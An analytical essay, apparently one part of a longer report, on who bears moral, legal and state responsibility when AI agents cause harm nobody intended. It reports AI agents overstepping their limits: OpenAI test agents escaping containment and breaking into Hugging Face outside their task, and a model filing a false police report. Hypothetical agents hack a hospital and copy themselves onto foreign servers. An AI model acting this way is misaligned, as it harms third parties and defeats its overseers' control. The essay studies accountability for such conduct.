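The last column shows whom the hospital's government should call first. For the secretly altered model, that is the company, even though a foreign state is to blame. If a state's agent has exceeded its orders, the government may need urgent help from the state that attacked it.

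The race case has the same answers as the case of the agent looking for waiting times, because the rivalry affected only how much testing the developer did. To identify the rivalry as a cause, investigators would have to ask which tests the developer skipped and who was rushing it.

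## Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended?

Suppose the agent that breaks into the hospital's computers to get waiting times also takes the records system offline, and a patient dies because her doctor can't look up her allergies. Nobody at the company intended her death or knew that the agent had broken in. The agent chose each step, but her family can't sue it, and punishing it would achieve nothing.

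Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, what they were doing. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused people who acted under force or in ignorance. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient a drug that the pharmacy mislabelled lacks knowledge.

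### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* occurs when someone suffers harm but no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that if an ordinary machine hurts someone, the manufacturer is responsible for a faulty design and the operator for using it wrongly, because each could have predicted what the machine would do. Neither can fully predict a machine whose behaviour changes as it learns after leaving the factory. Some machines also learn by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are a normal part of how they work. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover them.

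Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. But the weapon's programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it couldn't control its choice. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow believed a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he thought it would be wrong to use such weapons.

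Both arguments depend on the premise that people lose responsibility for a machine when they can no longer predict its particular actions. Much of the later debate is about whether that premise is true.

### Answering for a risk

A drunk driver can't predict whether he will hit anyone, but people blame him if he does, because he chose to drive and knew that drunk drivers kill people. By the same reasoning, a company can be to blame for an agent's break-in if it knew that such agents sometimes break into networks and released this one without adequate limits.

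In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich makes the related argument that commanders do control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, because it is deployed only if they order it. The argument for a responsibility gap assumes they have no such control. Similarly, the company decided whether its agent could reach the open internet, even though it didn't decide which sites the agent would visit.

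Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would enter this hospital's systems on a particular afternoon, but it was much easier to predict that an agent rewarded for every row it filled would try to get figures it had no permission to see. This reply to Matthias is stronger now than in 2004, because developers have published detailed accounts of their own agents breaking into other organisations.

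The reply succeeds whenever somebody knew, or should have known, about that kind of harm and had a safer option, but not if the harm was of a really new kind or the risk was so small that a careful person would have taken it. It also doesn't settle how much luck should matter. Two companies might release the same agent with the same carelessness, and only one of the agents might reach a hospital and cause harm. Philosophers disagree about whether the unlucky company deserves more blame, as they do about drunk drivers who hit someone, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

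### Sharing responsibility

Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that it is misleading to think of a self-driving car or a military robot as acting alone, because people set its goals, supervise it, and can change or stop it. He thinks it makes more sense to see the machine as collaborating with people who are in charge, and to look for responsibility in the parts those people play. If a company's AI agent causes a death, the engineer who designed the score it optimized, the manager who approved its release, and the operator who let it run overnight might each deserve some blame, even if none of them could have prevented the death alone.

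The company as a whole may also be at fault. Suppose one team saw the agent break into a network during a test, another team then released it, and the company had no procedure for passing on warnings. No employee both knew about the danger and decided to release the agent, but the company should have had such a procedure.

Several people can share responsibility for a harm when each of them did something wrong. But if everyone involved took all the care that anyone could reasonably ask, there is no blame to divide between them.

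Blame may fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, although Uber's engineers had turned off the car's emergency braking system.

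In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that a responsibility gap exists. He points out that we can hold someone responsible in several ways, such as judging their character, demanding an explanation or penalizing them. If one of these doesn't fit a case, another may. The company can explain its decisions to the dead woman's family, compensate them and correct the agent, even if no employee acted badly. This would meet most of the family's needs, but it helps less if they want somebody punished and nobody deserves it. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016, and worried that people would look for scapegoats to fill it.

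### Gaps worth tolerating

Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps might be welcome when every option wrongs somebody. A doctor who has two dying patients and one ventilator will feel guilty whichever patient she chooses. If the hospital lets a machine decide, she escapes some of that burden.

This seems right for unavoidable harms, provided that the people affected know about the arrangement and have some say in it. But the break-in was avoidable, and a company that expected the public to tolerate such accidents would have less reason to prevent the next one.

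The responsibility gap is therefore real but much narrower than Matthias thought. It arises mainly when everyone took reasonable care, or when nobody could have known such harm was possible. Even then somebody has to bear the cost, and the law can make a company pay without finding that anyone deserves blame.

### What a court would need

In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that politicians and experts want AI companies to face consequences when their agents hack other organisations, but that existing law may give no clear answer. The table gives a simplified list of the main possibilities under American law, which varies by state.

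| Legal route | What somebody must prove | Does lack of intent defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crime of unauthorised access | A person intentionally entered a computer without permission | Usually |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, a recognised injury and a causal link | No |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | No |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | An uncommon activity, highly dangerous even with reasonable care, caused physical harm | No |
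| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a civil wrong while doing the employer's work | No, but the AI would have to count as an employee |

### Crimes that require intent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that hacking laws are therefore poorly suited to agents. It is also hard to say that a company intended the access if none of its employees did, because American courts normally treat the intent of the employees who act for a company as the company's own.

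Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a law firm's post, suggests that prosecutors could use the Act's recklessness provision, and that a company might be liable if it deliberately turned off an AI's safeguards while leaving it connected to an outside network. But the provision requires that someone intentionally access a computer, even if they damage it only recklessly. It therefore fits a hacker who carelessly breaks something much better than it fits a careless laboratory. The post also notes that victims can sue for their losses under the Act, but they would still have to show a violation, and the Act excludes civil claims for negligent software design.

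A company can't always protect itself by knowing as little as possible. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts often treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who suspects that an agent is inside a hospital's network and tells staff not to look at the logs might meet this test. The test doesn't cover a manager who never considered the possibility.

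False police reports raise the same problem as break-ins. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Making a false police report is generally a crime only if the person knows it is false, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about this report when the model sent it.

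Responsibility is easier to assign when someone misuses AI. A US executive order of June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to enter computers illegally, as Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management* (2026) explains. A foreign officer who sends an AI agent into the hospital's computers plainly fits that description, although arresting him may be impossible.

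### Negligence

Negligence doesn't require anyone to have wanted the harm or known that it would happen. Keith (2026) writes in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* that a claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognised injury.

The hardest question is usually which precautions were reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand gave a famous answer in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. In symbols, failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

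*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose the company could restrict its agent to an approved list of websites for $20,000. The list would cut the chance of a break-in from 1% to 0.1%, and a break-in would do $5 million of harm. The list would prevent an expected loss of 0.009 × $5 million, or $45,000, which is more than its cost, so the company should have used it. If the company had good reason to think the chance was only 0.1% and the list would cut it to 0.01%, the expected saving would be $4,500, and going without the list would not be negligent. Warning signs therefore matter a great deal. If the agent had already broken into one network in a test, the company could no longer reasonably use the 0.1% estimate.

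Courts treat the formula as a guide and rarely have such exact numbers. American courts also often refuse compensation for purely financial losses between parties who have no contract, so the patient's family would have a better claim than a hospital that only had to pay consultants to restore its files. A company may also argue that it didn't cause the harm because its agent's behaviour was so unexpected. In California, a law called AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by claiming that the AI acted on its own, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

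### Product liability

Under strict liability, an injured person can often sue the maker of a defective product without showing that the maker was careless or intended harm. The defect may be in how the company made or designed the product, or in its failure to warn about a danger. In the United States, it is unsettled whether an AI system counts as a product. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and their case may help to settle the question, although it concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims, which include strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn.

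The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones.

Under the new directive, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning, so a developer can't easily escape liability by saying the system picked up the behaviour later. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If a defect or causal link is likely but the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove it, the court can presume that too.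 This would help the family, who could hardly analyse an AI model themselves.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of loss, such as death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. The family could sue, but the hospital couldn't recover the cost of restoring its records. A company also isn't liable for a product it hasn't put on the market or into service, so it may not be liable for a model that breaks out of a laboratory before release. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI.

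### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that uses explosives to clear a building site usually has to pay for any damage the blasting causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule, a form of strict liability, to uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful.

Strict liability and negligence lead to different results if the approved list of websites costs $60,000 rather than $20,000. The list prevents $45,000 of expected harm, so the company isn't negligent for going without it, and the hospital bears the loss when the agent breaks in. Under strict liability, the company bears the loss. This seems fairer, since the company benefits from the agent and the hospital never agreed to the risk.

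It isn't clear that using AI agents qualifies as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make the developer strictly liable. Using an agent to compile tables is already too common to qualify. Testing an agent's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off is a better candidate, but the harm has to be physical, so a patient's death might count and a stolen dataset probably wouldn't. A developer could also reply that the test would have been safe on a properly isolated computer. If so, the danger came from carelessness, and the victim should sue for negligence instead.

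Strict liability has another weakness when the possible harm exceeds the company's worth. Suppose a company worth $50 million has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 million, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $50,000. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 million to remove the danger. Keith reports that a panel at Congress discussed compulsory insurance as a remedy, using the Price-Anderson Act as a model. The 1957 Act requires operators of American nuclear plants to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund. An insurer could charge dangerous companies more, so they would pay for part of the risk before any accident.

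### Vicarious liability

Employers are often liable for wrongs their employees commit while doing their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The agent behaved much like a human researcher who breaks into the hospital to finish the company's survey. The company might have to pay for the researcher's break-in, even though it had forbidden break-ins, because he was trying to do its work.

A company can be liable for a wrong its employee commits, but an AI can't commit a legal wrong because it isn't a legal person and has no legal duties to break. It also has no money, and nobody can sue it. The term "AI agent" is misleading here because an agent in law is a person or company that acts for someone else, not a piece of software.

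Courts can avoid the problem by treating the AI's actions as the company's own. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia, in effect, that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own mistake about refunds. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The case was small and involved a wrong answer rather than a break-in, but the reasoning could also apply to an agent. Making AI systems legal persons would remove the obstacle too, but it might help companies more than victims, who could end up suing a program that has no money to pay them.

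### How much OpenAI is to blame for the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI made several of the choices that led to its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. To measure the most its models could do, it ran them without the filters that normally stop them from pursuing risky hacking. ACS, the Australian association of computing professionals, reports that OpenAI also gave the test environment limited network access so that the models could install software. The agents escaped through the software that provided this access. Each choice had a sensible purpose, but together they left only one barrier between the internet and a hacking agent without its usual filters.

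OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target or want its agents to escape. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that the company took active steps to contain them. A laboratory with weak containment is to blame for that weakness, but this is a much less serious fault than ordering an attack.

OpenAI's blame depends largely on what it could have foreseen. Its agents had compromised two accounts at Hugging Face and used them to send strange files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the researcher who found this activity, thinks that catching it then could have prevented the July intrusion. OpenAI has said that, in hindsight, "some early signals" should have led it to respond sooner.

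Hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were. There is no evidence that the May activity led to a breach, and an outsider found much of it months later. The alarm of 27 June is stronger evidence against OpenAI because its own staff saw agents scanning the internal network and let the test continue. When the company restarted its tests on 7 July after a further warning sign, it had good reason to think that some agents would try to leave the environment, even without knowing where they would go.

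OpenAI is therefore to blame for running a foreseeable risk, and more so after June than before. It is harder to say who within the company deserves the blame. The on-call staff are the obvious people to name because they let the test continue, but they may be taking blame that belongs to those who designed the test and decided how closely to monitor it.

Negligence fits these facts best. Hugging Face would still have to show that the law compensates the kind of losses it suffered, and it has preferred to work with OpenAI on the investigation. Product liability looks weak, because most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI had never released. Strict liability would probably fail because there was no physical harm. Criminal charges would require evidence that someone at OpenAI intended or knew of the access, and nobody has published any.

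### Does "rogue AI" hide human decisions?

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to describing the intrusion as the work of a rogue AI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. He thinks the system simply followed the instructions in its prompt, and that treating it like a person takes some of the pressure off the company.

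Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, takes a similar view. In The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he rejects the idea that agents "break loose" with desires of their own, saying that records of such incidents have shown the systems carrying out instructions.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told KTVU that the attack was "almost entirely self-directed" and that the agent had apparently chosen Hugging Face on its own. He compared the test to locking a student in a room with orders to do bad things, and coming back after the weekend to find that the student had left to steal the answers from the teacher's house.

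Shea-Blymyer is right about the target, since many of the agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Cools and Ferguson therefore overstate their case if they mean that the agents did only what their instructions said. But Shea-Blymyer's comparison also supports part of Cools's case, because somebody gave the student the order and didn't lock the door properly.

The two sides are answering different questions. The agents' choices explain why the victim was Hugging Face, but there could only be a victim because of OpenAI's choices. Only OpenAI's choices matter for blame, since nobody can reproach or fine an agent. Engineers need to understand both, because if they believed the agents had merely followed instructions, they would rewrite the instructions and might not change the training that made the agents so persistent. Troy Hunt, an Australian security researcher, told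 ACS that the cause might be "a bit of a combination of both" advanced capabilities and a lapse in safeguards.

"Rogue AI" is an acceptable description of behaviour that nobody ordered, but a company that uses the term to answer the question of who is responsible is making an excuse.

### The American inquiries and lawsuits

The FTC's investigation became public on 30 September 2026. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, the research group that examined the Hugging Face agents. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae reports that, as of early November, the agency had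 announced no formal action against either company.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a company intended harm, so its authority suits cases of unintended AI harm better than the hacking laws do. It must still show that the company harmed or misled consumers, which probably explains the interest in how companies market their AI systems.

In 2024 Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought it wrong to punish a developer for what others might do with its product. That dissent is compatible with his position on OpenAI, because Rytr's customers might have misused its tool, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents.

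Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. He asked the company for documents by 1 October, including an explanation of why it continued its tests after earlier signs of trouble. His letter accused OpenAI of knowing that the agents were misbehaving and letting the tests go on. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR's review, which he cited, did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the agents' unauthorised behaviour. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September. At the hearing, Hawley proposed the rule "if you break it, you pay for it." That would be strict liability, under which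 victims would not have to prove what a company knew.

A non-profit group, rather than Hugging Face or a government, filed the first lawsuit over the intrusion. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, seeking an order to prevent further break-ins but no damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

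LASST has only a weak connection to the intrusion. California's hacking law lets the owner of a computer sue, but LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's computers. It has therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over business practices that break other laws. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance of succeeding.

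The case will also test how the law treats intent. California's law punishes anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. LASST alleges that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The claim about the staff is more promising because the court can examine what they saw on 27 June and what they did next, whereas the claim about the agents invites a long argument over whether software can know anything. AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own, but it doesn't establish that anyone acted knowingly.

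Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, citing the Hugging Face intrusion among other incidents, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). LASST's proposed order is much narrower and would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers or causing such access. OpenAI could obey that order and still fail to notice the next escape. But if it kept running the same kind of test after so many break-ins, it would find it much harder to claim that it didn't know what might happen.

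## When is a state responsible for an AI system's actions abroad?

If a company's AI agent takes a hospital offline, an affected patient's family can sue the company. If the company is based abroad, the hospital's government may also want the company's home country to pay for the damage or prevent further break-ins. International law determines whether it can demand this. Australia faced the same question in September 2026, when it learned that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health portal.

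The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles aren't a treaty, but governments and courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. Under Article 2, a state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. The state must then stop the act, if it is continuing, and repair the harm.

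Both parts are necessary. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, notes that causing damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to break international law. The hospital's losses alone would therefore not prove a claim against any government.

### Whose acts count as the state's

Four of the Articles matter most for AI agents.

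| Rule | Whose acts count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | State organs, such as ministries, armed forces and regional governments | An army officer launches an agent against the hospital |
| Article 5 | Other bodies that the law empowers to use government authority, while they are using it | A private firm with legal powers to run border checks sends an agent into foreign databases |
| Article 8 | People acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A ministry tells a company to enter the hospital's network |
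| Article 11 | Anyone whose act the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government declares that a company's break-in was on its behalf and keeps using the access |

Article 5 does not cover a company merely because it sells AI models to a ministry, since selling models, like selling desks, does not involve using government authority.

The hardest part of applying Article 8 is deciding what counts as "control". In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 1986 that this support did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. For that, the United States would have needed *effective control* of the particular operations in which the abuses happened. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test, *overall control*,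 in the Tadić case. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it finances or equips the group and also helps plan or coordinate its military activities. The ICJ rejected this test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, so effective control is the safer guide.

Suppose a government pays for a company's hacking agents and helps plan where they will work, but the company alone runs the operation that hits a hospital. The government might have overall control, if a company can count as the kind of organised group the tribunal had in mind, but it would not have effective control. To prove effective control, the hospital's government would need evidence about that particular operation, and that evidence is probably in the other government's files.

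Under Article 11, a state is responsible for conduct that it adopts as its own after the event, which requires more than expressing approval. When Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ did not treat the seizure as Iran's act. The occupation became Iran's act once its leaders endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. If an AI system takes a hospital offline in a rival country, a government that only says it is pleased has not adopted the attack.

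State responsibility does not generally require intent. A state whose officers disable a hospital by mistake may be just as responsible as one whose officers meant to do it. But a state breaches some obligations only if it acts with a particular intent. Genocide, for example, requires an intention to destroy a group. Many lawyers also think a state can't unlawfully intervene in another state's affairs by accident, because intervention means trying to coerce the other state.

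### A military agent that exceeds its orders

In the earlier example, a military sent an agent against a rival army's supply network, and the agent shut down a computing company that also served a hospital. The officers could say they never authorised the shutdown. Under Article 7, a government cannot use that excuse for human soldiers, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, relies on this rule to argue that states remain responsible for AI systems they deploy.

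The rules on state responsibility are harder to apply to an AI agent than to a soldier because they assume human conduct. Boutin shows that the Articles and their official commentary refer throughout to the conduct of human beings, acting alone or together. She argues that if an officer supervises an agent that works too fast for him to follow, there may be no conduct of his that led to the harm. Samuli Haataja, who has written about autonomous cyber tools, also sees a difficulty here.

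Boutin links the harm to the state through human conduct, and looks further up the chain of command when the operator lacks real control. When the operator has real control, the operator's own conduct is the link. When an air defence system fires automatically, the link lies in the decisions to switch it on and set its limits. When an operator nominally approves a machine's recommendations but can't really assess them, the better link is the decision to adopt the system. She concludes that present systems create no gap in state responsibility, but doubts whether human conduct could still provide the link if machines developed beyond human control.

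Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds the matter simpler and imagines a military base with an automated defence system. Villagers fleeing an armed group approach at night, carrying machetes for protection, and the system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm the threat, and he authorises the attack. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval.

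In the second version, she argues, the state is responsible because its commander used a weapon that could not be relied on to attack only lawful targets. The first version is harder because a mistake may not breach the law of war. That law forbids attacks on civilians, but a commission that judged claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia in 2005 looked for an intention to target them. If an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach, the state isn't responsible for the villagers' deaths, whether the bad information came from an AI system or a sentry.

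Paola Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2023) similarly treats the use of an autonomous weapon as the act of the people who deploy it. This seems right for the military agent that shut down the hospital. An officer chose to release it into a network where it could reach other organisations' systems, and no rule requires the officer to have chosen the hospital.

The writers disagree about causation, however. Pacholska holds that the victim can establish responsibility without proving that the commander's act caused the harm. Boutin thinks that attribution depends on such a causal link, and Marques would ask whether the harm was a reasonably foreseeable result of deploying the system. The disagreement matters less once the victim asks for compensation, because Article 31 limits reparation to injury that the wrongful act caused. The hospital's government would have to show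 that the deployment caused its losses on any of these views.

A government might instead plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it impossible to obey the law. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually accept this excuse for a simple mechanical malfunction but not for an overlooked design flaw. The defence would be weak for a misaligned agent, because a state can't use it after accepting the risk, and any military that releases an agent now knows that such agents sometimes leave their assigned targets.

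Pacholska also thinks it would seem unfair to discipline a commander for using a system that passed every review and then failed in conditions like those of its tests. She therefore suggests treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state, much like its organs, so that their acts would count as the state's even if no human did wrong. No state or court has done this. Boutin dislikes a similar idea because it might encourage people to treat machines as moral or legal persons. Pacholska anticipates this objection and says her proposal concerns only the responsibility of states.

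Pacholska's proposal would help victims more than either writer makes clear. Under the present rules, the hospital's government may have to show what was wrong with a decision made inside a foreign military headquarters, whereas under the proposal it could start from the fact that the agent belonged to that military.

Some duties begin before anyone deploys a system. Boutin argues that a state must design and test military AI so that the AI can comply with the law of war. A treaty that many states have joined also requires them to review new weapons. A ministry that buys an agent can't avoid these duties by not asking the seller how the agent works. If the ministry skips the tests, the state might be in breach even if the agent never harms anyone.

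### A company's agent

The agent that broke into the hospital's systems to fill a table of waiting times is much harder to connect to a state. The company is not a state organ, it uses no government authority, and nobody in government told it to compile the table. A licence, tax break or research grant doesn't change this. Unless the government adopts the break-in as its own, the law of state responsibility doesn't attribute it to any state.

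The result is less obvious if the company was working for a government. Suppose a health ministry hires it to compile the table and tells it to use published figures. Under the commentary to Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The state may still be responsible if the break-in was really part of the job, or if the ministry had effective control of the operation.

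Outsourcing can therefore change whether a state is responsible. If soldiers run an agent and it strays into the hospital, their state is responsible under Article 7, but it may not be if a contractor was running the agent under lawful instructions. This gives governments a bad reason to use contractors, although Article 5 covers contractors with official powers, so Article 7 would apply to them too.

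### An agent nobody runs any more

Suppose the company goes bankrupt while its agent is still collecting waiting times. The agent has copied itself onto servers in six countries, some rented and some stolen, and no operator is left to call it back. Neither the six governments nor the company's home government has done anything, so the agent's next break-in is not attributable to any of them.

If a military had released the agent, the release would still be the state's act after the officers lost contact. The state could argue that the agent had changed so much after its release that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Marques would reject this argument for predictable kinds of spread. His example is Stuxnet, malicious software reportedly built to damage particular industrial equipment, which later turned up far from its target. A state that releases software able to copy itself can expect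 some copies to spread beyond the target.

If a rival government had since taken over the agent's command channel, any attack it ordered would be the rival's act instead.

### A state's duty to prevent harm from its territory

Even when an act is not attributable to a state, the state may have broken the law by failing to deal with it. *Due diligence* is a state's duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm to other states that originates in its territory. This duty concerns what the government itself did or failed to do, so the victim needn't prove that the government controlled the company or the agent.

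The leading case arose in October 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. Although Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, the ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the minefield and warned nobody. The Court declined to assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but it allowed Britain to prove Albania's knowledge with indirect evidence, such as the close watch Albania kept on the channel.

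A victim of an AI agent would be in much the same position as Britain in the Corfu Channel case, because another government would control the evidence. The victim could point to earlier incidents involving the same company, the company's reports to its regulator, or government tests of the same model. None of these would prove that officials knew about this particular agent, but together they might support an inference that they did.

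The duty can also apply to ordinary business. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible after fumes from a private smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State, though nobody at the smelter intended the harm. The fumes were visible and continuous, whereas an agent's intrusion may be over before any official hears of it.

How far due diligence applies online is disputed. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by international lawyers invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats it as binding law. According to the 2017 edition, a state must take all feasible measures to end a cyber operation from its territory if it knows or should know about it, and if the operation violates another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences. Because private companies do not owe most of the obligations that correspond to those rights, the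 lawyers asked whether the operation would have been unlawful if the state had carried it out. Most of them saw no general duty to monitor networks or to prevent operations that nobody had yet detected.

France, Germany and the Netherlands accept a duty of this kind in cyberspace. The United States and Britain say they don't see enough state practice to establish one, and Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. UN members have agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, its doubts make the rule much less useful to victims of those companies' agents.

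Even where states accept a duty of due diligence, a government that never asks its AI laboratories what their agents are doing may have less of a duty to act than one that asks, because it will usually know less. The duty also covers what a state should know, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Due diligence works better for the agent that nobody runs. The hospital's government can tell each of the six host governments which server to look at, and a government that could then disconnect the server but refuses has little excuse.

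### Paying without having done wrong

Satellites are under a stricter rule. The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a launching state pay for damage its space object causes on the ground, even if the state took every precaution. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site, so a government can be liable for a private company's satellite.

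In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, and claimed roughly C$6 million under a treaty that should have made it unnecessary to argue about fault. In 1981 it accepted C$3 million, about a fifth of what it had spent, and the Soviet Union did not admit liability.

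A similar treaty for AI agents would solve the hospital's main difficulty, because its government would have to show where the agent came from but not what any official knew or intended. This would be a new rule, since international law, as Pacholska observes, makes states responsible for their objects only under special regimes such as the one for space. Boutin suggests that states discuss strict liability for military AI and accepts that they would have to adopt new rules to create it.

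The negotiators would have trouble deciding which state counts as the launching state. An American company might train a model that a French firm then runs on Irish servers. When states launch an object jointly, the space treaty lets the victim claim the full amount from any of them, and the state that pays can seek contributions from the others. The same rule for AI would be generous to victims, but Ireland might reasonably object to paying for a model it had no part in building. The treaty's definition of damage would also have to change. It covers death, injury and harm to property, so the patient's family could claim, but it probably wouldn't cover copied files.

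Governments accepted strict liability for damage caused by space objects when only a few states launched them and every launch was easy to detect. A similar treaty for AI agents would be harder to negotiate and enforce because millions of people can start one. It would be easier if the treaty covered only the most capable models, or only tests of hacking ability.

### What the victim may lawfully do

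A government needs no special justification for steps that are unfriendly but lawful, which international lawyers call *retorsion*. It can cut the agent's connections to its own networks, ban the company's products, or expel diplomats. The case is more difficult when a government wants to do something that would normally be illegal, such as breaking into a data centre abroad to shut the agent down.

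| Justification | Must another state be responsible? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | Yes | Must aim to end or repair the breach; proportionate; no force |
| Necessity | No | The only way to avert a grave and imminent danger |
| Self-defence | Disputed | An armed attack; force must be necessary and proportionate |

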